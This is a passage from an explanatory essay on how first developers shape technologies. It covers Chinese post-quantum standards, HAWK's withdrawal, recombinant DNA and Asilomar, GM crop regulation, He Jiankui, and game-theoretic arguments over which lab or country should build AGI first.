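In February 2025, China announced its own search for new public-key methods, and Wang (2025) forwarded the announcement to NIST's public mailing list. The programme invited proposals from around the world, and ICCS's *Introduction to the Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program* gives a submission period from October 2025 to June 2026. Chen (2026), in *China likely to have standards for post-quantum crytography in 3 years*, reports that a leading expert expects national standards by about 2029.

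The technical disagreement is about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, which underlie most of the new methods. NIST's main standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes keys much shorter. The Chinese cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun argues that this structure somewhat reduces security, and Chinese researchers have concentrated on lattices without it (Fine Day Radio's *China Expected to Set New Encryption Standards Within 3 Years, Expert Predicts*). Germany's information security agency also recommends an unstructured design, FrodoKEM, as a cautious choice. Its smallest public key is 9,616 bytes, compared with 800 for the smallest version of NIST's standard.

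If China adopts different methods, it may do so partly out of distrust of American standards and partly because of this technical judgement, and the two reasons are hard to separate. Chinese researchers have also entered NIST's contests, so the programmes share a good deal of knowledge. Companies that trade in both markets may have to support two sets of algorithms.

### The withdrawal of HAWK

NIST is still looking for more ways to sign documents. One candidate was HAWK, a lattice-based scheme whose designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had reached the third round of the contest when Anthropic, an American AI company, announced in July 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found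 an attack on it, working with one researcher for a week.

The best attacks on lattices work on blocks, and the number of steps they need grows exponentially with block size. The new attack roughly halves the block size needed to recover a secret key. An attack that would have taken 2¹²⁸ steps would therefore take about 2⁶⁴, which is within reach of a well-funded attacker. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July (The Hacker News, 2026).

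No one had to change any software, because HAWK was not yet in use. An intelligence agency that found the same weakness would have had a reason to stay silent until people were using it.

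## Genetic engineering and the rules its first scientists wrote

American intelligence officials tried to restrain the academics who published public-key cryptography. In genetic engineering, which began in the same decade, the scientists who made the first discoveries proposed limits on their own work, so the field is a good place to look for the lasting influence of a first developer's values.

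Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, worked out the basic method in 1973:

1. An enzyme cuts DNA at a particular short sequence, leaving a few unpaired letters at each end.
2. The same enzyme cuts open a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA. The ends match, so the two pieces stick together, and another enzyme seals the joins.
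3. Bacteria take up the plasmid, which also carries a gene for antibiotic resistance. An antibiotic then kills the bacteria that did not take it up.
4. The survivors multiply, copying the new gene each time they divide.

### The 1974 pause

Paul Berg, another Stanford biochemist, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after a colleague warned him that the bacteria might escape and infect people.

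*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The 11 signatories admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Cohen and Boyer both signed, although they had as much to gain as anyone from pressing ahead.

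Every laboratory observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. This was fairly easy because the pause covered a narrow range of experiments, lasted about seven months and affected few laboratories, most of which depended on public grants. Other countries were also cautious. A British government working party reported on the same hazards in January 1975, so a British first developer might well have acted similarly.

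### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

| Risk | Main precautions | Example |
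|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or drinking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes |
| Low | Safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols, no pipetting by mouth | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria | Copying unidentified pieces of mammal DNA in bacteria |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Some work with dangerous microbes |

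The scientists ruled out a few experiments for the time being, including work with DNA from the most dangerous microbes. They also wanted researchers to use bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside a laboratory, which would protect the public even if someone made a mistake.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. Private companies did not have to follow them, although most said they would.

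The guidelines soon affected which group made human insulin first. In 1978 a Harvard team wanted to copy the human insulin gene in bacteria. The rules required the strictest containment for this, so the team worked at Porton Down, a British military research site, where it copied a rat gene by mistake. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, worked with chemists who built the human gene from scratch. The rules did not require the same containment for a synthetic gene, and Genentech's group succeeded first.

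The NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments. Fredrickson, then the agency's director, titled the chapter of his memoir on 1979 to 1981 "Winding Down". Researchers had found that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* colonised the human gut poorly. In another experiment, mice that ate bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus did not become infected.

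Berg and colleagues proposed in 1975 that precautions should be strict at first and change with the evidence, so the later loosening of the rules was not the usual case of developers drifting from their original commitments. The scientists who judged the risk stood to benefit from looser rules, but routine gene copying has not caused the epidemics they feared.

Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* credits Asilomar with influencing the biosafety levels that laboratories around the world still use. But microbiologists already had sealed laboratories for dangerous germs, so other rule-writers would probably have settled on a similar scale.

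### Biopreparat and the other subjects Asilomar left out

The Asilomar meeting was about laboratory accidents. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), wrote that it concentrated "on the means, not the ends" and excluded the genetic modification of people. Some biologists complained at the time. According to Inf'OGM (2025), Robert Sinsheimer said the meeting gave no explicit consideration to broader social and ethical questions. Berg and colleagues gave commerce one sentence, warning that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems later.

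The organisers also left out biological weapons. According to Rice University, many people considered the subject largely settled because governments had already signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling such weapons.

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, was then expanding a secret weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug organisation and grew to employ about 30,000 people. Its scientists worked on antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax, the kind of experiment the 1974 signatories had asked everyone to defer. Western governments learned much of this only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

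Soviet scientists had attended Asilomar, but a discussion of weapons there would probably not have stopped Biopreparat, because Soviet leaders were prepared to break a treaty they had helped to write. The biologists' norm influenced people who wanted grants and published their results, but it had little effect on a state working in secret. American openness even helped the Soviet program, since its scientists could read how the method worked.

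### Cheap licences for the basic method

Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause. According to the National Academies, the two inventors hesitated at first, and years of discussion with the NIH and Congress followed. Berg feared the application would make his safety warnings look self-interested. In 1978 the NIH decided to let universities patent such inventions, and the patent office granted the first patent in December 1980.

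Stanford offered a licence to any company that wanted one. Companies paid $10,000 to sign and at least $10,000 a year, plus royalties that were usually 1% or less of finished-product sales. Academic researchers paid nothing. By the time the patents expired in 1997, 468 companies had taken licences and sold products worth about $35 billion. Stanford and the University of California had received about $255 million, or 0.7% of those sales.

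The licence was cheap partly out of generosity and partly out of caution. Companies doubted that the patent would survive in court, and the low price gave them little reason to challenge it. A company that owned the method might have kept it for its own products.

Not all universities license as freely as Stanford did. In the 1980s, Harvard gave the chemical company DuPont exclusive rights to its patented cancer-prone mouse, and DuPont's conditions annoyed researchers for years. Stanford's choice therefore made a real difference to who could use genetic engineering in its first two decades. It probably had little effect on whether the industry would exist, because the method was public and Stanford had lost the right to patent it abroad by publishing before it applied.

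### Monsanto's crops

In January 1983 three teams announced at the same conference in Miami that they had put foreign genes into plant cells. One worked at the American chemical company Monsanto, another at Washington University in St Louis and the third in Ghent, Belgium. If any one of them had been first, the others would have caught up within months.

Monsanto had more influence over the early products. It sold the weedkiller glyphosate as Roundup, and in 1996 it launched soybeans that could survive the chemical, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Buyers had to promise not to save seed to replant, and Monsanto sued farmers who did. Herbicide-tolerant varieties now grow on more than 90% of American soybean land.

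Herbicide tolerance suited Monsanto's competitors as well as Monsanto. By 1987, the Belgian company Plant Genetic Systems had made plants that tolerated a different weedkiller, so herbicide-tolerant crops would almost certainly have reached farmers without Monsanto. A public plant-breeding institute might have started with another trait, such as disease resistance.

### Whether Monsanto turned Europe against the technology

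From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, and its farmers still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize that Monsanto developed. Many people blame the company. In late 1996 American soybeans began arriving in Europe with Monsanto's modified variety mixed in and unlabelled. In 1998 Monsanto ran an advertising campaign in Britain that many people found patronising, and the next year its chairman, Robert Shapiro, acknowledged that the company had antagonised more people than it had persuaded.

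The best evidence for this view is a British tomato purée. In February 1996 two supermarket chains began selling purée made from a genetically modified tomato developed by Zeneca. It was labelled as genetically modified, cost less than ordinary purée, and sold well. Sales collapsed only after the public row of 1998 and 1999, when supermarkets rushed to remove modified ingredients from their food.

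European opposition to genetically modified food also had causes that predated Monsanto's soybeans. The European Community had adopted special laws for genetically modified organisms in 1990, six years before the soybeans arrived, and surveys show that Europeans' optimism about biotechnology was falling from 1991. In March 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE. The admission damaged trust in food regulators across Europe, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Zeneca's purée kept selling for more than two years afterwards.

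The details of Europe's policy match its farm interests well. European governments were already paying to dispose of surplus food, so a crop that lowered costs appealed to them less than it did to American exporters. But livestock farmers needed imported soya, and Europe kept buying modified soya for feed and does not require labels on meat from animals that ate it. Europeans accepted insulin from modified bacteria with little controversy, which suggests that they objected more to genetic engineering in food and farming than to the technology itself.

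Monsanto probably made the backlash faster and angrier. Since the laws and the falling optimism came first, Europe would probably have been more restrictive than the United States even if Zeneca had led the industry. It is harder to say whether a six-year halt would have followed.

### Rules for products and rules for processes

American officials decided in 1986 that existing laws were enough to regulate genetically modified products. A new food would face much the same safety standard no matter how it was bred. But the method still mattered in some cases. The Department of Agriculture reviewed many modified plants because scientists had used DNA from a plant pest to make them. In 2016 it told the developer of a gene-edited mushroom that no review was necessary because the mushroom contained no such DNA.

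European law based its rules on the method used to alter a crop. A company that puts a gene for herbicide tolerance into a plant in the laboratory needs an authorisation, which can take many years. A company can also produce herbicide tolerance by exposing seeds to chemicals that cause random mutations and selecting the plants that survive the herbicide. Crops made this way, which the German company BASF sells in Europe, are exempt from that requirement.

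The same companies offered the same crops on both sides of the Atlantic, so the difference in outcome must come mainly from institutions and public opinion. This resembles Heilbroner's account of interchangeable parts, which came from France but succeeded in the United States. European scientists were among the first to modify plants, but Europe did not develop a large industry in modified crops. BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012.

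### Europe's 2026 reform

Gene editing made the European approach harder to defend. CRISPR, which the biochemists Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier described in 2012, lets scientists cut DNA at a chosen point, and the result can be identical to a natural mutation. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants still fell under the law on genetically modified organisms.

The EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. It sets lighter rules for plants with changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Food made from these plants needs no label, but seed bags must carry one, and organic farmers may not use the plants. The old rules on authorisation and labelling still apply to plants with more complex changes, and member states may ban their cultivation. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls this the most radical change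 to these laws in three decades.

Parliament insisted on barring plants that tolerate herbicides or make insecticides from the lighter category, however small the genetic change. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) lists both as excluded traits, and they match the traits that Monsanto and its rivals sold first. The exclusion is probably the clearest lasting mark that the industry's first products have left on European law. Critics also object that these crops encourage heavier spraying or harm insects, so it is not purely a reaction to Monsanto.

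According to the European Commission, the rules will apply from 17 July 2028, and officials are still drafting the detailed procedures. The reform does not cover farm animals or microorganisms (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026). Slovakia announced a lawsuit against the reform on 2 September, arguing that all gene-edited plants are genetically modified organisms under the 2018 ruling. SAFE (2026), a consumer group, supports the case.

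Britain has had a similar dispute. In June the High Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully when it dropped compulsory labelling and traceability for gene-edited organisms, according to GMWatch's *Review 606* (2026).

### He Jiankui and inherited changes

Gene editing also raised the question of whether to make genetic changes in people, which Asilomar had avoided. A person who develops from an edited embryo can pass the changes on to their children. In January 2015 Doudna held a small meeting in California, partly modelled on Asilomar, and two of Asilomar's organisers, Berg and David Baltimore, attended. The participants urged scientists not to attempt births from edited embryos yet. An international summit that December called it irresponsible to proceed until there was evidence of safety and broad public agreement.

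He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway and used CRISPR on embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls. Their father had HIV, but doctors already had safe ways to prevent him from passing it on. The edits also did not reproduce the natural mutation known to protect people. Several American scientists had known of He's plans, and none had stopped him or alerted the public.

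Scientists condemned He Jiankui almost unanimously. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. Although a state punished him, rather than the scientists who had written the norm, their norm gave other scientists and officials an agreed standard to judge him by.

The 1974 pause held in a field with few laboratories and skills that were hard to acquire. By 2018 thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR, and one determined person was enough to break the norm. CRISPR's developers could do little about that, though Charpentier and another pioneer, Feng Zhang, joined Berg in calling for a worldwide moratorium in 2019.

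Most governments still forbid such births. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues reviewed the policies of 96 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none expressly allowed it. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred regulators from considering applications to try it. In May 2025 three organisations of gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium, but later that year American start-ups were raising money to research embryo editing.

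### The meeting fifty years later

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the 50th anniversary of the 1975 meeting (Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*). The original meeting had dealt with one safety problem, but the new one had five themes, including weapons research, artificial intelligence and "mirror life" (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) notes that the organisers also invited indigenous organisations and early-career scientists.

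The participants reached no single conclusion. Over the next three months they wrote 27 separate "entreaties", each of which needed support from at least 10% of attendees. One condemned biological weapons, a subject the first meeting had skipped. Another proposed controls on the data used to train AI models for biology.

Rice University reports that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, and that within a month of the model's publication a user had added the missing data and posted the altered model online.

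Critics objected to the meeting itself. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports an open statement in which campaigners and academics argued that scientists should not be left to regulate themselves. In 1975 the scientists needed the agreement of little more than one funding agency to turn their proposals into rules. The entreaties have no equivalent backer and bind nobody.

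## The argument that AI must be built by the right actor

The right-actor claim is that a particular company or country should build advanced AI first because the long-run outcome will be better if it does. Several founders of today's leading AI companies feared the technology but followed this reasoning and decided to build it themselves before somebody worse did. Most of them have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. By contrast, the biologists who feared that recombinant DNA might be dangerous stopped some of their own experiments and asked everyone else to stop too.

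### From Altman's email to national policy

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". That December he and Musk announced OpenAI, a non-profit. Tech Emails lists Altman's email among the exhibits from Musk's later lawsuit.

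OpenAI's founders hoped to influence the course of AI by developing AGI first. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote that with enough money they had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Nine days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and warned that China would do whatever it took to get OpenAI's work. Greg Brockman, another founder, replied that the non-profit should become a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually a government project. OpenAI (2024) published these emails to defend itself against Musk.

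Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's case in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) depends less on winning. It says safety researchers need the most capable models, because the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic also accepted that this research might speed up the release of dangerous technology. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls the strategy "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused companies among the frontier labs, the firms that train the most capable models, than leave the field to others.

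In the national version of the argument, the right actor is a country rather than a company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. The line is quoted in a summary of *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper that argues against him. He thought an international treaty on safety was "fanciful", according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic also wrote that democracies needed to keep the lead.

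According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the Trump administration has publicly championed deregulation to avoid holding back American companies in the race against China, while its officials privately admit that a fully hands-off approach will not work. China's official language is more cooperative. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI and warned that a few countries and companies could keep the technology to themselves. But his government has not given up its goal of leading in AI by 2030.

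Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects the idea that AI must be built by the right actor. According to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*, he argued that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions".

### Five premises and some invented numbers

The claim needs all of these to be true:

1. Somebody will build AGI soon, whatever the would-be entrant does.
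2. Entering the race changes who gets there first.
3. Developers differ in ways that affect the outcome.
4. The difference lasts.
5. Entering does not add more risk than it removes.

Suppose a good future has a value of 1, and a careful developer is deciding whether to enter the AI race. Entering would give it a 25% chance of being first in place of a less careful rival, and being first would avert a loss of 0.15. If half of that benefit lasts, the expected gain from entering is 0.25 × 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.019. If entering also speeds up the race and adds a 2% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of 0.02, it does slightly more harm than good. If the whole benefit lasts, the gain is 0.0375, which outweighs the added risk.

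| Assumption changed | Gain | Net effect after 0.02 of added risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | −0.001 |
| The whole difference lasts | 0.0375 | +0.0175 |
| One in three of its wins displaces an equally careful lab | 0.0125 | −0.0075 |
| The whole difference lasts, but it is 0.05 and not 0.15 | 0.0125 | −0.0075 |
| Its safety research also cuts risk by 0.01, whoever wins | 0.029 | +0.009 |

Nobody can estimate the real quantities well enough to tell these cases apart, so a founder who is sure that entry helps must be relying on something other than calculation, usually a strong belief about one premise.

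### If it is coming anyway

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go further than Altman. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and they argue that physical limits and economic incentives have already fixed which technologies people will develop, when and in what form. Their evidence includes simultaneous inventions. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both found the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886, for example, and Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both ran jet engines in 1937. They also estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

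They also cite societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and a professional army.

Their examples are hand-picked, like the 1922 list of duplicate inventions, and support a claim about broad timing better than one about form. The Aztec case even counts against their conclusion. The Aztecs had no steel, guns or horses, and the Spanish and their local allies destroyed the Aztec state within about two years. The two societies had developed along similar lines, but that did not protect the one that was behind when they met.

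Barnett and his co-founders are more convincing about bans. They argue that countries can restrict nuclear power because coal and gas are close substitutes, but have not managed to give up nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. They reply to the example of human cloning that its advantages would take decades to appear, so we can learn little from a ban that has lasted one generation. They accept that restrictions can cause delay and treat this as a small concession, but delay is the main purpose of a restriction for anyone who thinks safety research needs more time.

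If Barnett and colleagues are right, Altman had no reason to mind whether Google built AGI first. They accept the premise that somebody will build AGI but reject the premise that it matters who does. On their view, an entrant can only make AGI arrive sooner, which they favour because they expect full automation to be a great benefit. They also have a business interest in automation, and their essay ends with a job advertisement.

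Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees with them about AI's arrival but not about its outcome. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable". But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do.

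Whether AGI is coming soon also depends partly on how many people act as if it is. In the usual argument for a national race, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* objects that racing makes the rival more likely to race, so a country cannot treat its rival's decision as fixed.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, one ahead and one behind, that can each race or pause. When they see the risk of catastrophe as small compared with the danger of letting the other win, both race. At higher risk, both would prefer a joint pause, but each fears the other will cheat. When the risk is higher still, a state does better to pause even if its rival keeps racing. The paper uses a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of experts, so its conclusions depend on governments believing the risk is about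 that high.

### Whose place the entrant takes

OpenAI's entry did change who was first at something important. In December 2018 Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant without a dramatic change. Four years later it released ChatGPT, and Google had to respond. It is less clear that Altman wanted this kind of displacement, because by then OpenAI had taken billions of dollars from Microsoft, a company much like Google.

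Anthropic later caught up with OpenAI and, on many measures, passed it. But some of its gains came at the expense of OpenAI, whose founders had also presented their lab as the careful one. The third row of the table covers this case.

People who fund a lab face the same question. In a LessWrong discussion titled *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, an early investor in Anthropic said that the founders would have raised the same amount without him, perhaps on better terms. He agreed that nobody could be sure whether the safety work his money had supported made up for the faster development.

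Anthropic's research argument is a good answer to part of this objection, because a lab that stays near the frontier can publish safety methods that its rivals adopt. Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, used it for safety research, and released Claude only when the gap to the best public models was smaller. But staying near the frontier costs billions of dollars, and raising that money means competing for customers.

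### Competition and caution

Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who later joined Anthropic, described two frames for thinking about advanced AI in *How to make the best of the most important century?* on Cold Takes. People in the "competition" frame care most about who builds it first, while those in the "caution" frame worry most that someone will build it too fast or too carelessly. The two frames often support opposite actions, such as speeding up a favoured lab or slowing everybody down.

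Karnofsky gave weight to both winning the competition and preventing accidents, but he expected people to overrate competition because helping the good side win is more exciting than preventing an accident that nobody intends. It is also more lucrative, since it usually means speeding up a particular company or country. He thought people would be overconfident about which side was good and would find it easier to fear a rival than an AI system that nobody controls.

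The first developer's intentions matter a great deal if it is easy to make AI do what its developer intends. If it is very hard, the developer may lose control, and then its good intentions don't help. If the chance of losing control is 40% whoever builds AGI, better intentions make a difference only in the other 60% of cases, so the 0.15 in the worked example falls to 0.09. Better precautions, however, might reduce the 40% itself.

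Experts have disagreed widely about how likely such failures are to drastically worsen the future. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some put the chance below 5% and others above 95%.

The two frames can also support the same policy. Karnofsky mentions the idea that one country should hurry now to gain a clear lead, then use that lead to be careful. This requires the leader to know how long its lead is and to stop while rivals are still catching up. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, since work did not slow after American officers learned how far behind Germany was.

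The United States and China probably differ more than two frontier labs in California do, but that difference does not show that a lead would have the effects people fear. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks which capabilities a country would have to lead on, by how much and for how long. He also asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

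### What has to last

A careful first developer must keep its standards while it competes. Anthropic hoped to make this easier by getting companies to compete on safety, in a "race to the top". But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) now thinks that investing in safety is not enough, and wants the industry to slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. Since his company leads the field by many measures, his view is significant evidence against relying on the leader's example alone.

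For the argument to hold, the first developer must also be able to limit the harm from later ones. If a careful lab builds a safe AGI and a reckless lab builds an unsafe one a year later, the careful lab has helped only if its system, or rules adopted in the meantime, can contain the unsafe one. A permanent lead would solve this problem but create other dangers.

### Models of the race

Economists have built several formal models of the harm that new entrants might do. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom". When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, and both the pace of development and the risk of doom rise.

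Firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and a catastrophe means a loss of 30. If a firm stays out, its rivals cause a catastrophe with probability 20%, so its expected loss is 6. If it enters, it has a 25% chance of the prize, but the risk of catastrophe rises to 21%. Its expected result is then 2.5 − 6.3 = −3.8, which is better than −6 but worse than the zero it would get if no firm raced.

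In their model, the right actor could be a company or a government. A company that convincingly commits to going slower should lead its rivals to slow down too, and a government project designed to put safety first can lower the risk for everyone. An ordinary private entrant doesn't fit either description very well, because it has investors to repay and its promises are hard to enforce.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models the race between three labs, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. The danger at any moment has two parts, one from how powerful the current model is and the other from how quickly a lab advances to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety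 research at the normal rate cuts them by about 64%.

In the model, three racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three-quarters of the accumulated danger falls in the last three months, before safety research has had time to catch up. A common rule that served all three labs' interests would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. Without such a rule, the chance would still be 53.6% even if every lab raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power.

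The headline figures illustrate a scenario and are not predictions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and assumed other inputs. The difference between racing and the common rule is more informative than the figures themselves. Most of that gap comes from the contest for the prize, and the contest still explains a good part of it in the version that starts from a 25% risk. The three labs are identical, so the race arises without any of them being worse than the others.

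Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all labs, because its rivals slow down only partly, and may not slow down at all if the prize is structured differently. Gan is therefore more pessimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about leading by example. Adding labs also raises the total risk in the cases Gan calculates. The main omission from these models is a lab that cares about harm to everyone else, as the right actor is supposed to. But such a lab would still have to keep pace with rivals to stay relevant. People seem to respond to a race in a similar way, since participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) made less safe choices when they fell behind.

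### When firms would rather stop

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what makes such an agreement hard to reach.

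When the risk is high enough, each of the two firms in the model wants to stop if and only if the other does. They do stop if each can see immediately that the other has stopped, but if they find out slowly, racing forever can become self-reinforcing. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational and not a "crazy type" that will never stop. Two rational firms almost always stop in time when trust is high, but when trust is low they race until disaster, even if both are willing to stop.

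*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists, models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of it. Racing makes both firms' profits grow faster but adds a yearly risk of losing everything. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, and by 5% if both kept level with safety. Both firms then prefer to go slowly together if the risk from racing is more than 5% a year. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and the slower pace is the only one when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

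This is a problem for the right-actor claim, because people who make it usually argue that their rivals cannot be trusted. A company that believes this will race even if a joint slowdown would be better for it. Its rivals will probably notice and trust it less.

The claim may still be justified if the distrust is accurate. A government that was sure its rival would never stop would gain nothing by waiting. But it should want evidence about that rival, and according to the models, money is better spent on ways to check what others are doing than on going faster.

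### Everyone thinks they are the right one

In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk, who was asking for control of OpenAI. They reminded him that he feared Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship", and said they feared it too. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk left the board in February 2018 and started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. Altman, Musk and the founders of Anthropic have each at some point thought that another of them should not be the one to build AGI.

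Honest error, as well as self-interest, can lead founders to start a lab that does harm. Suppose that one more lab would do harm of 0.01 on some scale, and that ten groups of founders each estimate the effect honestly, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.02. Each group has a 31% chance of wrongly concluding that its lab would help. The chance that at least one group enters is about 97.5%, and on average three do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this by its usual name, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. A founder who thinks entry looks good should therefore ask why other informed people considered the same question and stayed out.

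This argument implies that a founder's sincerity is weak evidence that another lab would do good, since we would expect to meet sincere founders whether or not it would. It doesn't prove that starting another lab is harmful. If one more lab would do good, it is an advantage that somebody is likely to start one.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is similarly suspicious of Amodei's call for a slowdown. He agrees that the commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A leading company that would benefit from freezing everyone's position in the race is a poor judge of when to do so. Bueno de Mesquita has suggested a less cynical motive, which is that companies may support common rules because the rules relieve them of the pressure to cut corners.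 Since either motive could lead a company to call for a slowdown, the useful test is whether it accepts rules that somebody else writes and enforces.

Some of Amodei's critics have turned the national argument against him. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a slower pace in the United States would help the wrong actor, China. Anthropic itself had warned that democracies must keep the lead, so it now has to explain how the United States could slow down and stay ahead, or persuade China to slow down as well.

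## How well AI developers' early commitments have lasted and spread

A careful lab can improve the long-run outcome only if it stays careful or gets its rivals to copy it. OpenAI and Anthropic made unusual public promises early on, and enough time has passed to see what happened to those promises.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

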